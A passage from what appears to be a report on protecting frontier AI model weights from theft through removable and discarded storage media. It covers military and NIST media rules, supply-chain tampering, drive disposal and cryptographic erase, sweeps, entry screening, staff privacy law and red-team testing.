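The attacker's identity is less certain. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reported that people inside the effort doubted this, though in late 2016 the US government listed Agent.btz among the names it associated with Russian intelligence. The Brookings article also qualifies the claim that the worm led to the creation of Cyber Command. Military leaders were already considering the merger that formed the command before November 2008, and the clean-up sped it up.

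The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. The department banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010, according to Lumifi. It also rushed out the Host Based Security System, new software for monitoring and controlling individual computers. The ban was unpopular with officers in the field, many of whom used drives to download combat imagery or share reports after an operation, according to a Washington Post passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011). The department partly lifted the ban once other protections were in place.

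Those protections did not prevent the next large loss, in which data left a network rather than malware entering it. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, to rewritable discs and gave the documents to WikiLeaks. Manning had permission to use SIPRNet, and a scan of the discs for malicious code would have found nothing.

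Cyber Command issued order 10-133, also in 2010, in response to that kind of loss. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* shows how companies with access to SIPRNet had to carry it out. They first stopped all transfers, then disabled writing to removable media on every connected computer, tested that it was off, and kept records for later audits. A company that still needed transfers had to name the people who would make them and get a letter from its government customer accepting the risk. Each additional person required a new letter.

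The company also had to log every transfer: the date and time, the document's subject, type and size, the person who requested it, the person who copied it, and the computer involved. Recording both people makes it easier to check one person's account against the other's. Size would be the most useful entry for an AI developer, because a 400 GB transfer described as a diagnostic log would need an explanation.

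The system has lasted. In the version of June 2026, STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) lists five things that military inspectors check on SIPRNet:

- Writing to removable media is off by default on all machines.
- Any exception goes through the device-control module of the Host Based Security System.
- A senior official has approved each person who may transfer data.
- A security manager keeps the list of those people.
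- Written procedures exist for using removable media.

Urgent, short-term operations in the field are exempt if proper facilities are not yet available.

AI developers could copy most of this, with changes to address two limitations. First, the default restriction is on writing, so it is much better suited to preventing data theft like Manning's than malware infections like Agent.btz. The contractors' checklist addresses incoming code through a separate rule that staff must scan flash media in both directions. Second, the order's definition of removable media excludes backup tapes and disks unless the organisation intends to distribute them. That may be reasonable for an office network, but a developer's backup can contain a complete copy of the weights.

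The history is better evidence of which rules an organisation can sustain than of which rules work. A total ban lasted about 15 months before it was relaxed to meet the needs of people in the field, while named exceptions have lasted 16 years. The inspection rules do not show how many leaks the exceptions have allowed or prevented.

### NIST's rule on the use of media

Outside the military, the usual reference is control MP-7, "Media Use", in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. The control has two parts, whose text appears in CSF Tools' *MP-7*. The first is a sentence with blanks for the organisation to fill in:

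[Restrict or prohibit] the use of [types of media] on [systems or components] using [controls].

The second has no blanks. It prohibits portable storage devices in the organisation's systems "when such devices have no identifiable owner".

Open Security Architecture's *MP-07 Media Use* reproduces NIST's broad definition of media, which covers flash drives, tapes, optical discs, removable hard disks and mobile devices that can store information. The control therefore applies to hot-swap drives, which a USB allow-list misses. Open Security Architecture also lists an optional addition that prohibits sanitisation-resistant media, which staff cannot reliably wipe. This prohibition would be sensible for any drive that has carried weights.

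SP 800-171 is a shorter set of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its second revision, which RAND cites, has two requirements on this subject. Requirement 3.8.7 covers the use of removable media. The accompanying discussion, which the compliance company Truyo reproduces, suggests physical cages over ports or removing the ability to insert, read or write to a device. Requirement 3.8.8 bans portable drives without an identifiable owner. The third revision combines the two requirements as 03.08.07. The summary of 03.08.07 in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 03.08.07* closely follows MP-7.

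RAND's levels draw on both documents. SL3 calls for the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent. SL4 calls for controls in line with the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and Cloudaware's *MP-7 Media Use (L)(M)(H)* shows that this includes MP-7. So a developer that meets SL3 or SL4 has some rule about media, but how much protection the rule gives depends on how the blanks are filled in. A company could say it had implemented the control whether it used sealed ports and locked drive bays to prohibit all removable media on every server that holds weights, or used a paragraph in the staff handbook to restrict personal flash drives on office laptops.

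The ownership rule is harder to weaken. According to Truyo's *MP.L2-3.8.8*, the owner may be a person, an organisation or a project, and the rule is meant to make somebody responsible for dealing with known weaknesses in the device, such as malicious code. A drive found in a car park has no identifiable owner, so under this rule nobody may plug it in, even to find out whose it is.

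## Buying, tracking and destroying storage media

A drive that someone tampered with before delivery can still pass NIST's ownership rule, because the company that bought it is its identifiable owner. Staff will then add its serial number to the allow-list, and every later check at the port will confirm that it is the right drive. Security therefore has to cover the drive from purchase until destruction.

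### One drive from order to shredder

The table follows the technician's company-issued diagnostic drive through its life.

| Step | Attack it hinders | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | A dishonest or state-controlled maker or dealer | Supplier's identity, products and importance |
| Purchase | Someone slipping in a drive of their own | Order number, model, quantity, buyer |
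| Delivery in sealed packaging | Alteration or swapping on the way | Seal numbers, courier, time, signatures |
| Inspection | Counterfeits, altered hardware or firmware | Inspector, photographs, firmware version |
| Registration | Unknown drives connecting to servers | Serial number and the two people who approved it |
| Labelling | Mix-ups between networks | Label number and the data the drive may hold |
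| Issue to a named person | Use that nobody can trace | Name, task, date due back |
| Transport | Theft or substitution between sites | Carrier, seal numbers, time of each handover |
| Return | Unnoticed loss, code picked up elsewhere | Date, condition, scan result |
| Erasure or destruction | Recovery of leftover data | Certificate with serial number and method |

An attacker who wants to alter a drive for one company has to know which parcel is going there. A simple precaution is to order drives for the whole company and pick the ones for the server room at random. If someone has altered one drive in an order of 500 and staff pick five, the altered drive has a 1% chance of reaching the servers. This does not help if every drive in the order is compromised.

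An intact tamper-evident seal shows at most that nobody opened the parcel after the sender closed it, and a capable attacker may be able to copy the seal. Seals work better if the sender gives the buyer the seal numbers separately, because a thief who replaces the whole package then also has to know the right number.

Staff inspecting a drive can compare its weight and circuit board with those of a trusted sample. Firmware is harder to check because the drive itself reports which version it runs. Buyers can reduce this problem by choosing drives that accept only firmware signed by the maker, although this does not protect against a dishonest maker.

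Comparing purchase records with the inventory can reveal missing drives. Every drive the company has bought should be in storage, on issue or destroyed. If it bought 200 and the inventory lists 140 in storage, 37 on issue and 21 destroyed, two are missing. Someone who does not buy or issue the drives should do the count, because a buyer or issuer could hide a theft by changing the figures.

SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that contains the rule on media use (MP-7), covers much of this in its media-protection family. MP-3 requires labels that show how staff may handle and distribute the media. MP-4 requires physical control and secure storage until staff erase or destroy the media. MP-5 allows only authorised people to transport media outside controlled areas and requires them to document the transport. MP-6 requires sanitisation, meaning the removal of data beyond practical recovery, before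 media leave the organisation or are reused. The organisation decides which media most of these rules cover, as it does for MP-7. The family contains little on where a drive came from, which the catalogue covers separately under supply-chain risk.

### Tampering before delivery

In 2017 IBM warned customers that USB drives it had shipped with some of its Storwize storage systems contained malware. The drives held a tool for setting up the new equipment, so customers would have expected to plug them in. Nothing suggests that anyone was targeting a particular customer. An allow-list would have accepted the drives because they were genuine, but a malware scan on arrival could have caught the infected file.

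Such a scan would probably miss altered firmware. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a group of attackers, which it called the Equation Group, whose tools could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands in a way that survived reformatting. The case is evidence that firmware can be altered, but it doesn't show that drives often arrive altered, because Kaspersky found the change on very few computers and the attackers could install it through malware without touching the parcel.

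There is also evidence of equipment being intercepted in transit, using a method that would work on drives. An internal US National Security Agency (NSA) document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff opening shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and sending the equipment on to its buyers.

Inspecting parcels does not help when the supplier is compromised. RAND lists Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read the secret messages of dozens of countries that used them. A customer could have followed every step in the table, received exactly the machine it ordered, and still had its messages read.

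RAND also cites alleged Chinese tampering with hardware that ended up in the servers of leading US companies and government suppliers. That case is much weaker evidence than Crypto AG, whose ownership is documented. RAND's list includes a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte that revealed firmware flaws affecting millions of servers. The flaws were not deliberate, but a buyer would still have brought them into the data centre.

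These cases show that states have tampered with equipment before delivery and that infected drives have come from a reputable maker. They do not show how often either happens, and none involved the theft of a frontier model.

### From reviewed suppliers to a short list

RAND's higher security levels are stricter about who may supply hardware. At SL3, all servers, staff devices and accessories must come from companies that have been reviewed and found reasonably secure. RAND suggests reputable, independent companies and advises against those accused of espionage. An ordinary purchasing department could meet this requirement.

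SL4 adds an audit of the source code in all hardware used on devices. RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. For a drive, the audit would include the firmware, which the maker may not want to show to a customer. At SL5, the developer must either build the hardware itself or buy from sources that well-informed outsiders continuously vet and recommend. RAND's example is a short list of highly trusted providers from the national security community. A private company would struggle to write such a list because much of the evidence about compromised suppliers is secret.

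The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues breaks this into separate controls, most of which refer to NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161:

- The supplier inventory lists each direct supplier, what it provides, which system uses the product and how critical it is.
- Lists of qualified bidders and qualified manufacturers keep unknown sellers out.
- Contracts pass the security requirements on to subcontractors, and the developer also looks into suppliers further up the chain.
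- Testing includes counterfeit detection and checks of where components came from.
- Staff physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- Staff test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting a delivery, to see whether the security features work.

The sample test does not cover drives, though a developer could extend it to them. If 50 drives in a delivery of 1,000 are counterfeit, a random sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If an attacker has altered a single drive, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a dishonest dealer than a targeted attack, so it makes more sense to inspect every one of the few drives that will connect to servers with weights.

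Thiergart and colleagues also ask for a diverse supply base where feasible. This keeps a cluster running when one supplier fails, but it does less to prevent theft, because many servers may hold a full copy of the weights and an attacker needs access to only one. Adding a second drive maker also gives the attacker another company to compromise and means auditors have to review another set of firmware.

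Buyers' choices may be limited. The Foundation for American Innovation says few companies make the main AI-specific hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage over terms. A handful of manufacturers also make most of the world's flash memory. US agencies are narrowing the choice further by banning some foreign-made data centre equipment, partly through a Federal Communications Commission list of prohibited items, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues mention a US programme for trusted chip factories that could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

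Version 0.1 of the draft has supply-chain controls but no media-protection family, and an update in June 2026 did not add one. On the standard's website, Thiergart and colleagues still describe the draft as version 0.1, with 43 controls in ten families. They promise a detailed mapping from the US Department of Defense's Impact Level 6 and the frameworks behind it, including FedRAMP High. Until they publish that mapping, developers have to decide for themselves how MP-3 to MP-6 should apply to model weights.

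Work on the lower level, SL3, has moved faster. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, that a developer could introduce in stages within six to twelve months.

### How many drives a cluster discards

Portable drives are easy to count because a company needs few of them. The drives inside the servers are a larger problem. They hold more data, and they leave the building whenever they fail or the company replaces its equipment. The number of failures follows from two figures:

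failures per year = number of drives × annual failure rate

Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes statistics on its own drives, has reported annual failure rates of roughly 1 to 2% for hard drives in recent years. The rate was about 1% for a much smaller group of solid-state drives.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, with eight accelerators and ten solid-state drives in each server, for a total of 12,500 servers and 125,000 drives. At an annual failure rate of 1%, 1,250 drives fail each year, or three to four a day. At 0.5% the yearly total would be 625, and at 2% it would be 2,500. These estimates are rough because Backblaze uses its solid-state drives mainly to boot storage servers, whereas an AI cluster frequently writes large checkpoints, which may wear drives out faster. They also omit any separate shared storage system.

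Server replacement accounts for more discarded drives than failure does. If the company replaces its servers after five years, it also discards all the drives that came with them, an average of 25,000 a year, or twenty times the number that fail. But server replacement is a planned project with its own staff and budget, while drives fail at any hour and swapping them out looks like routine maintenance.

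The data on a discarded drive depends on how the drive was used. A 3.84 TB drive, a common size in servers, can hold two complete copies of Kimi K3. Servers that handle customer requests may keep a whole copy of a model so they can restart quickly. A training cluster may spread a checkpoint over many drives, so each holds only a small part. A "failed" drive can also be mostly readable, because monitoring software often retires a drive after a modest number of errors.

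### Removal and warranty returns

The developer's own technicians, the server maker's engineers or, in a rented data centre, the landlord's staff may handle a failed drive. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson treats the security of a shared AI data centre as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, although Mondaq notes that the draft emphasises the operators' duties more. Joint responsibility is risky for a failed drive because each party may assume that another will destroy it. The contract should therefore specify who owns the drive and who may take it out of the room.

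Under an ordinary warranty, the maker replaces a faulty drive and expects the old one back. The faulty drive goes by courier to a repair centre, where staff may examine it, repair it or pass it to another company. If it still holds readable weights, the developer has given them to a third party. RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 extends the ban to the protected setup, so returning an unerased drive under warranty would break the rules at both levels.

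Developers have little reason to return a failed drive that has held weights. Server makers such as Dell and HPE sell an option that lets customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements. A developer without that option can keep the drives by giving up the warranty claim and buying replacements. At an assumed $2,000 per drive, replacing all 1,250 failed drives would cost $2.5 million a year, which is small compared with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

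The same care applies when a whole server goes back. Besides the drives in the front bays, it may contain a small start-up drive on the circuit board, and the memory of the baseboard management controller may still hold passwords.

Routine removals also give an insider an excuse to take a drive. With three or four failures a day, one more drive on a trolley attracts no attention, and a technician could report a healthy drive as broken. Before anyone removes a drive, a second person should check the request against the server's own error logs. The technician can then scan the drive's serial number at the bay and put it in a locked container, and whoever destroys the drive scans the number again. If the second scan doesn't happen within a day or two, someone should investigate. RAND's SL3 requires records of every authorised copy of the full weights, and these should include the drives' serial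 numbers so that investigators can tell which copy a missing drive contained.

RAND lists waste disposal as a way to get physical access to data, since searching discarded equipment is easy and carries little risk. Disposal can fail even at a company with ample money and legal staff, as it did at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which announced a $35 million settlement in 2022, the bank's wealth management business hired a moving company with no experience of data destruction to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold many of them, and some later appeared on an internet auction site, still holding customers' data. In a separate disposal, the firm lost track of 42 servers. The servers could encrypt their data, but the firm had left encryption off for years.

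### Erasing and shredding

The usual US guide to sanitising storage media is NIST's SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Its second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced a version from 2014. In the draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard argue that sanitisation has become more pressing because attackers may turn to data left on discarded media as access controls and encryption improve. They define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a method that defeats someone who buys old drives at auction may not be enough against a state laboratory.

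The guide distinguishes three methods. *Clear* overwrites or resets the drive with ordinary commands, which stops simple recovery software. It is weak on solid-state drives because they have spare areas that ordinary commands cannot reach. *Purge* uses stronger techniques, such as a sanitise command built into the drive, and should prevent recovery even in a laboratory. *Destroy* should do the same and also makes the drive unusable. Clearing is not enough for a drive that has held weights, even if the drive will stay in the company, because its next user may have no right to see them.

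The revised SP 800-88 moved away from step-by-step instructions and now concentrates on running an organisation-wide programme, according to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST's notice announcing the final version. For most techniques, the guide refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard), NSA specifications or another standard the organisation has approved. A developer that says it follows SP 800-88 should therefore also say which technical standard it uses.

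BitRaser reports that the revision limits shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive category of data, because parts of a damaged drive may remain readable. BitRaser sells erasure software, so it has an interest in discouraging shredding, but the concern is reasonable because modern drives store data so densely. A 2 TB microSD card holds about 12 GB per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 millimetres square would have held about 48 GB on average, more than an output cap might allow out in several weeks.

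Reading data from a fragment of a shredded chip would take a very well-equipped laboratory, if it is possible at all, because shredding destroys much of the chip's wiring and the drive scatters each file over many places. Shredding is enough to stop most attackers. A developer worried about the most capable states can also melt or burn the pieces.

Someone also has to check the result. *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, Connolly's guide from the erasure company Blancco, separates verification from validation. Roughly, verification checks whether the erasure finished properly on a drive, and validation checks whether the result is good enough for the data the drive held. The certificate records the drive's maker, model and serial number, along with the method and technique used. The serial number links the certificate to the purchase record, whereas a count such as "40 drives destroyed" does not identify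 the drives.

### Destroying the key instead

Destroying the encryption key purges a drive that has only ever held encrypted data, because none of the data can be read without the key. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It takes seconds, whereas overwriting the 245 TB server drive described earlier would take almost 23 hours at 3 GB/s.

This works only if the encryption was on before the first sensitive file arrived, since any earlier data may remain unencrypted. The encryption must also be strong and correctly implemented, and no copy of the key can survive anywhere, including in backups. RAND's SL5 helps meet the last condition by requiring that there be no way to recover a lost key for the weights. Losing the key therefore means losing the data, even if an administrator has only forgotten a password, but there is no spare key for a thief to find.

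Where an encryption key is stored matters most when a drive fails. Many server drives encrypt their contents with a key stored on the drive itself. A working drive can delete this key on command, but if the drive fails first, someone who repairs it may find the key intact. If the drive needs no password to unlock, it will then decrypt everything for them. It is safer for the server to encrypt the data before writing them, with a key that never reaches the drive. The company can then delete the key even if the drive no longer responds, although it is hard to prove that every copy is gone. NIST's guide advises caution about keys held outside the drive, and its revision clarifies when they may be acceptable.

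Each drive also needs its own key. If 125,000 drives share a key, the company can't destroy that key when one drive fails without losing the data on all the others.

When a drive that held weights fails, it is best to destroy its encryption key before a technician opens the bay, and to shred the drive afterwards. Destroying the key first protects the weights while the drive is on its way to the shredder. The drive still needs shredding because a copy of the key may have been overlooked.

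A newer approach ties the key to approved hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the company OPAQUE for developers who run their models on other organisations' machines. The weights stay encrypted until signed measurements of the machine's processors and software show that it meets the developer's conditions. A key server then releases the key to that one workload, and the developer can later withdraw access. Weights on a drive that a customer threw away would still be encrypted.

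OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the specification is still a developer preview, and its public tests check only the logic, using made-up hardware evidence. Help Net Security also points out that an attacker who has extracted an approved machine's signing key can produce valid signatures. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, so a company that discards old servers has to account for their processors as well as their drives.

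## Searching for unauthorised media and testing the controls

Purchase and disposal records cover the drives a company owns, but not a memory card someone brings from home or a copy of the weights a researcher made without telling anyone. Developers can look for these by searching computers and networks with software, physically sweeping rooms and machines, and screening people at the door. How well each method works depends largely on how long the device or copy stays in place.

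### Searching with software

Operating systems normally record when a device connects and the information it supplies about itself. If every server sends these records to a central store, security staff can compare them with the list of approved drives and the tasks for which the company issued them. Refused connections also deserve attention, as does a drive that disappears from a server's bay and returns 40 minutes later. A technician could have read the missing drive on another machine in the meantime.

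New hardware on the network is fairly easy to find this way. RAND's SL2 requires the organisation to see and track every network device, and SL3 extends constant monitoring to printers, keyboards and thermostats. At SL4, software must match every communication in the monitoring logs to one of a small set of known activities. Any communication that doesn't match raises an alert, and staff then either add the activity to the set or treat it as a breach.

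Stray copies of the weights are harder to find. The simplest method is to calculate a hash of every file and compare it with the hashes of the real weight files. This finds exact copies, such as a forgotten checkpoint, but misses compressed and converted copies, because changing a single number in a file changes its hash. Searching by size finds more of them, because few files on an office network exceed 50 GB and staff can check each one that does. Someone deliberately hiding a copy can still split it up or encrypt it, so these searches are better at finding accidental copies than stolen ones.

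SL3 is meant to prevent staff from making such copies by denying even authorised users direct read access to the weights. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows don't meet this requirement, including popular software for debugging and studying how a model works internally. A developer that keeps using those tools still has to search for copies.

No software search will find a device that never connects to a monitored computer, such as a recorder above a ceiling tile.

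### Sweeping rooms and machines

At SL3, RAND wants staff to sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL5, it wants them to inspect all devices on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, bugs, replaced cables and anything else that should not be there.

The usual tool for finding hidden electronics is a non-linear junction detector, which looks like a metal detector on a pole. It transmits a radio signal and detects the echoes that semiconductor chips produce at two or three times the original frequency. The chips don't need power to produce these echoes, so the method also works on a memory card or a switched-off phone.

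A non-linear junction detector has a short range. Mobility Engineering's *Remote Detection of Electronic Devices* (2018) gives a maximum of about 2 metres and a typical range of 15 to 30 centimetres. Small objects have to be closer. SpyPro's product page *Simple Non-linear Junction Detector* lists 7 to 10 centimetres for a SIM card and 15 to 25 for a phone, while ComSec LLC's *Non-Linear Junction Detector* lists up to 20 centimetres for a nano-SIM, the smallest common kind. A microSD card is slightly larger than a nano-SIM and is probably about as hard to find. These are sellers' figures, and they don't show how often an operator finds a hidden card.

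The detector's short range makes searches slow. A room 10 metres square with walls 3 metres high has 320 square metres of floor, wall and ceiling. If the detector covers a strip 15 centimetres wide and the operator moves it at 20 centimetres a second, one pass takes about three hours, not including the insides of cupboards. The detector is of little use inside a server rack, where almost everything contains chips, so staff have to check each machine by eye against photographs and an inventory.

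Dogs can help find hidden storage devices in offices and storerooms. In *Feasibility of Canine Detection of Mass Storage Devices* (2017), DeGreeff, Cerreta and Rispoli found several chemicals common to the odours of SIM cards, SD cards and USB drives, and concluded that trained dogs could find such devices with few false alerts. The U.S. Secret Service's *Show me* (2025) describes a training exercise in which a Labrador found a microSD card in the battery compartment of a television remote. According to the American Kennel Club, companies have also used such dogs to look for surveillance devices planted by insiders.

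There is little evidence on how often dogs succeed. Pumphrey Law Firm's *What is an Electronic Detection Dog?* quotes a Seattle detective's estimate that his dog found something human searchers would have missed 25% of the time. That is a handler's opinion of his own dog, and it doesn't count anything that both the dog and the people missed. A server room full of drives would probably confuse a dog for the same reason it defeats the junction detector.

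### How often to sweep

Suppose a sweep finds a device with a probability of 0.8 if the device is there at the time. The figure is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a measured one. For a device that stays for less than the interval between sweeps, and whose owner doesn't know the schedule, the chance of finding it is:

chance of finding the device = 0.8 × time present ÷ time between sweeps

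For longer stays, the device has to survive several sweeps, each of which misses it with a probability of 0.2.

| Device present for | Monthly sweeps | Weekly sweeps | Daily sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 3 days | 8% | 34% | 99% |
| 30 days | 80% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90 days | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A hidden transmitter sending 10 megabits a second would need about three days to send the 330 GB compressed copy of Kimi K3, and a planted device could realistically stay in place that long. At 1 megabit a second it would need a month, and weekly sweeps would almost certainly find it in that time.

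The highest figures are optimistic because they hold only if each sweep has an independent chance of finding a device. If staff missed a device because their detector can't reach it, they will probably miss it again next week. A fixed schedule also helps an insider, who can remove the device the night before a sweep, so it is better to sweep on unpredictable days.

An hour is more than enough to copy all of Kimi K3 to a fast portable drive. Even if every search were perfect, monthly sweeps would find a device that was there for an hour only 0.14% of the time, so better search equipment does not solve this problem. Sweeps defend against devices that someone plants and leaves. To prevent quick copying, the developer has to block portable drives at the port or stop people from bringing them in.

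Supervision also covers the time between sweeps. At SL4, guards and digital systems must prevent any one or two people from reaching the protected setup without further approval. At SL5, nobody, including fully authorised staff, may use the system without another trusted person present. That second person has to understand the work well enough to notice an extra drive.

### Screening people at the door

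RAND's ban on digital devices near the weights begins at SL4, with staff leaving phones and laptops in lockers outside. For the wider network, RAND suggests that employees might get exceptions but visitors never should. A similar rule applies from SL3 to any isolated room where researchers can work freely with the weights. Security must stop anyone from carrying storage devices in or out, and RAND limits access to 50 people, so the guards have few people to search.

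The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts a small lobby with two interlocking doors at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, with sensors that detect a second person slipping through. This lets guards deal with one person at a time. They need to search people on the way in, which can stop an infected drive, and on the way out, which is the last chance to find a drive that somebody took from a server.

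Published tests of screening at building entrances mostly use weapons, and the results are poor. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into federal buildings in a bag, and guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests (GAO, *Federal Protective Service*, 2025). The Federal Protective Service ran nearly 500 tests of its own between 2020 and 2023, and guards missed about half of the items.

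GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports worse results from a later round of tests, in which investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities and staff did not detect it at any of them. This is weak evidence about determined screening, because these hospitals and clinics try to be welcoming and only two had metal detectors. The results at those two are more relevant. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that one detector was not in use and that officers did not act when the other sounded an alarm. At eight of 16 facilities, investigators also got into areas closed to the public.

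Guards at an AI data centre would see fewer visitors and could search them more thoroughly, but they would be looking for something far smaller than a baton. A memory card contains little metal, so a metal detector sensitive enough to find one would probably also react to zips and belt buckles. The strength of a detector's response also depends on the object's angle, as NIST shows with a test knife. X-ray machines can show a card in a bag, but an operator has to notice it among coins and keys.

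Body scanners might do better. *Imageless Contraband Detection Using a Millimeter-Wave Dynamic Antenna Array* (2024) reports an experiment in which a scanner detected, with over 90% accuracy, whether a person was carrying a hidden gun-shaped metal object. The scanner did not form an image of the body, which protects privacy. The researchers expect the method to work on smaller and non-metallic objects if the signal is strong enough, but they have not shown this.

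None of these tests used a memory card, and there appears to be no published rate at which checkpoints detect them. A developer should therefore assume that someone who hides a card carefully has a good chance of getting it through. Guards' work is easier if nobody may bring anything in. If people carry no bags and wear overalls without pockets, a guard who finds any object knows that something is wrong without having to recognise the object.

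### Staff privacy and employment law

Door searches and monitoring intrude on people, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. Thiergart and colleagues tie the intensity of monitoring to a person's access. People in the lowest tiers undergo periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, and sign an acknowledgement that the company monitors them. The few people with custody of the weights work under intensive monitoring. The draft also reproduces NIST's warning that using personnel records to look for insider threats could raise significant privacy concerns, and its advice to involve lawyers.

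Laws on searching and monitoring employees vary by place. US private employers can generally search their own premises and equipment if staff know the policy in advance, though states add their own rules. New York, for example, requires written notice before an employer monitors email or internet use. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with limited exceptions. This affects the occasional integrity testing of employees that RAND recommends for SL4. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, although some forms have deterred misconduct.

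Employers may also have to pay staff for the time they spend being searched. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not require pay for warehouse workers waiting to go through anti-theft screening. In 2020 California's highest court ruled that under state law Apple had to pay shop staff for time spent on bag searches. If 50 people each pass a checkpoint four times a day and each search takes three minutes, the company loses ten hours of working time a day. A company could afford this for one room, but searching people across a whole campus would be expensive.

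European Union data protection law requires monitoring to have a lawful basis and be proportionate to its purpose. In Germany, a company with a works council (the elected body that represents employees) generally needs the council's agreement for routine searches and for software that can monitor staff. Both rules favour searching the few people who can reach the weights over searching everyone who works for the company.

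A ban on electronics also needs exceptions for hearing aids, insulin pumps and other medical devices. Disability law in many countries requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, so a developer should decide in advance how it will inspect and approve these devices.

### The dropped-drive experiment

Whether a control works depends partly on how people behave when nobody is watching. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016) tested this in April 2015 by leaving 297 USB drives in 30 places around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, including car parks, corridors and libraries. Some drives had no label. Others had keys attached, a return address, or the words "confidential" or "final exam solutions".

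The files on the drives were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the team could tell when someone opened one on a computer with an internet connection. No code ran automatically. People opened files on 135 drives, or 45%. Someone opened the first within six minutes, and the median delay was 6.9 hours.

Tischer and colleagues give a success rate of 45 to 98%, where the upper limit counts all 290 drives that people took. The true upper limit is 254 drives, or 86%, because the researchers also report that people returned 36 drives that nobody had connected.

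Of 62 people who plugged in a drive and answered a survey, 68% said they wanted to return it and 18% said they were curious. Most (68%) took no precautions. Five deliberately used a computer they were willing to sacrifice, and one said it belonged to the university. Drives with a return address were opened less often than unlabelled ones (29% against 45%), probably because people could find the owner without looking inside, though the difference could be chance.

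The rate at an AI company could be quite different. Nearly all the respondents were students, and two earlier studies that Tischer and colleagues cite found rates of 37% and 17%. Even 17% is far too high for a control that one mistake can defeat, so training alone, as at SL2, is not enough.

A developer could run the same test on its own premises. RAND's SL2 already includes drills that imitate attackers' tactics to find and train employees who don't follow the rules. It would be useful to record how many people hand a drive to the security team as well as how many plug one in, because anyone who reports a drive alerts the company to the others.

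### Trying to take data out

At SL4, RAND calls for two kinds of trial exfiltration. In the automated kind, software inside the protected setup repeatedly tries to copy itself and to contact a computer on the internet, and any success reveals a gap in the isolation. In the manual kind, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get them out, and the developer then closes the routes the team finds.

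Software can repeat its test every few minutes, so it quickly detects a changed firewall setting, but it can only try the routes its programmers thought of. It also can't test whether someone could carry a drive in and out of the building. To test the controls on media, someone with a real technician's pass could try to bring in a drive, connect it to a server, copy a file of random numbers as large as the weights, and walk out. The developer learns most if it records what stopped the tester, who noticed and how long that took, because a port may have blocked the drive correctly while nobody read the alert.

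The security team can also hide blank memory cards before a sweep and count how many the searchers find. This would replace the assumed detection rate of 0.8 with a measured one, although small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If searchers find 16 of 20 cards, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

Tests are of little use if nobody learns from the failures. GAO found that the Federal Protective Service could not use its hundreds of covert tests to improve detection, partly because the records did not identify specific causes and guards did not always get training that addressed them. GAO's recommendations to fix this were still open in May 2026. If testers record only that the guard missed the item, nobody can tell from the record whether to change the training, the staffing or the machine.

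Red teams, groups hired to attack a system as a real opponent would, test all the controls together. From SL3 up, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials to simulate an insider. It also requires the developer to have the physical security of its buildings tested. At SL4, the outside team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. A failed attack by such a team is encouraging but not conclusive, because a state can spend years on an attack.

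Decoys are meant to detect real intruders instead of simulated ones. An example in SL3 is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has any reason to use. Most staff do not know the decoy exists, and the security team gets an alert if anyone opens the files. RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. It does not give their reasons, but one clear weakness is that an insider who knows where the real weights are has no need to touch the fake ones, and neither does a technician with a drive. Decoys are more likely to catch an outsider who is exploring the network. They cost little and should cause few false alarms, so they may be worth having as long as nothing else depends on them.

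### Independent layers

Since every one of these controls can fail, RAND requires several. SL3 has two independent security layers, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and nothing links their failures, both fail together 1% of the time:

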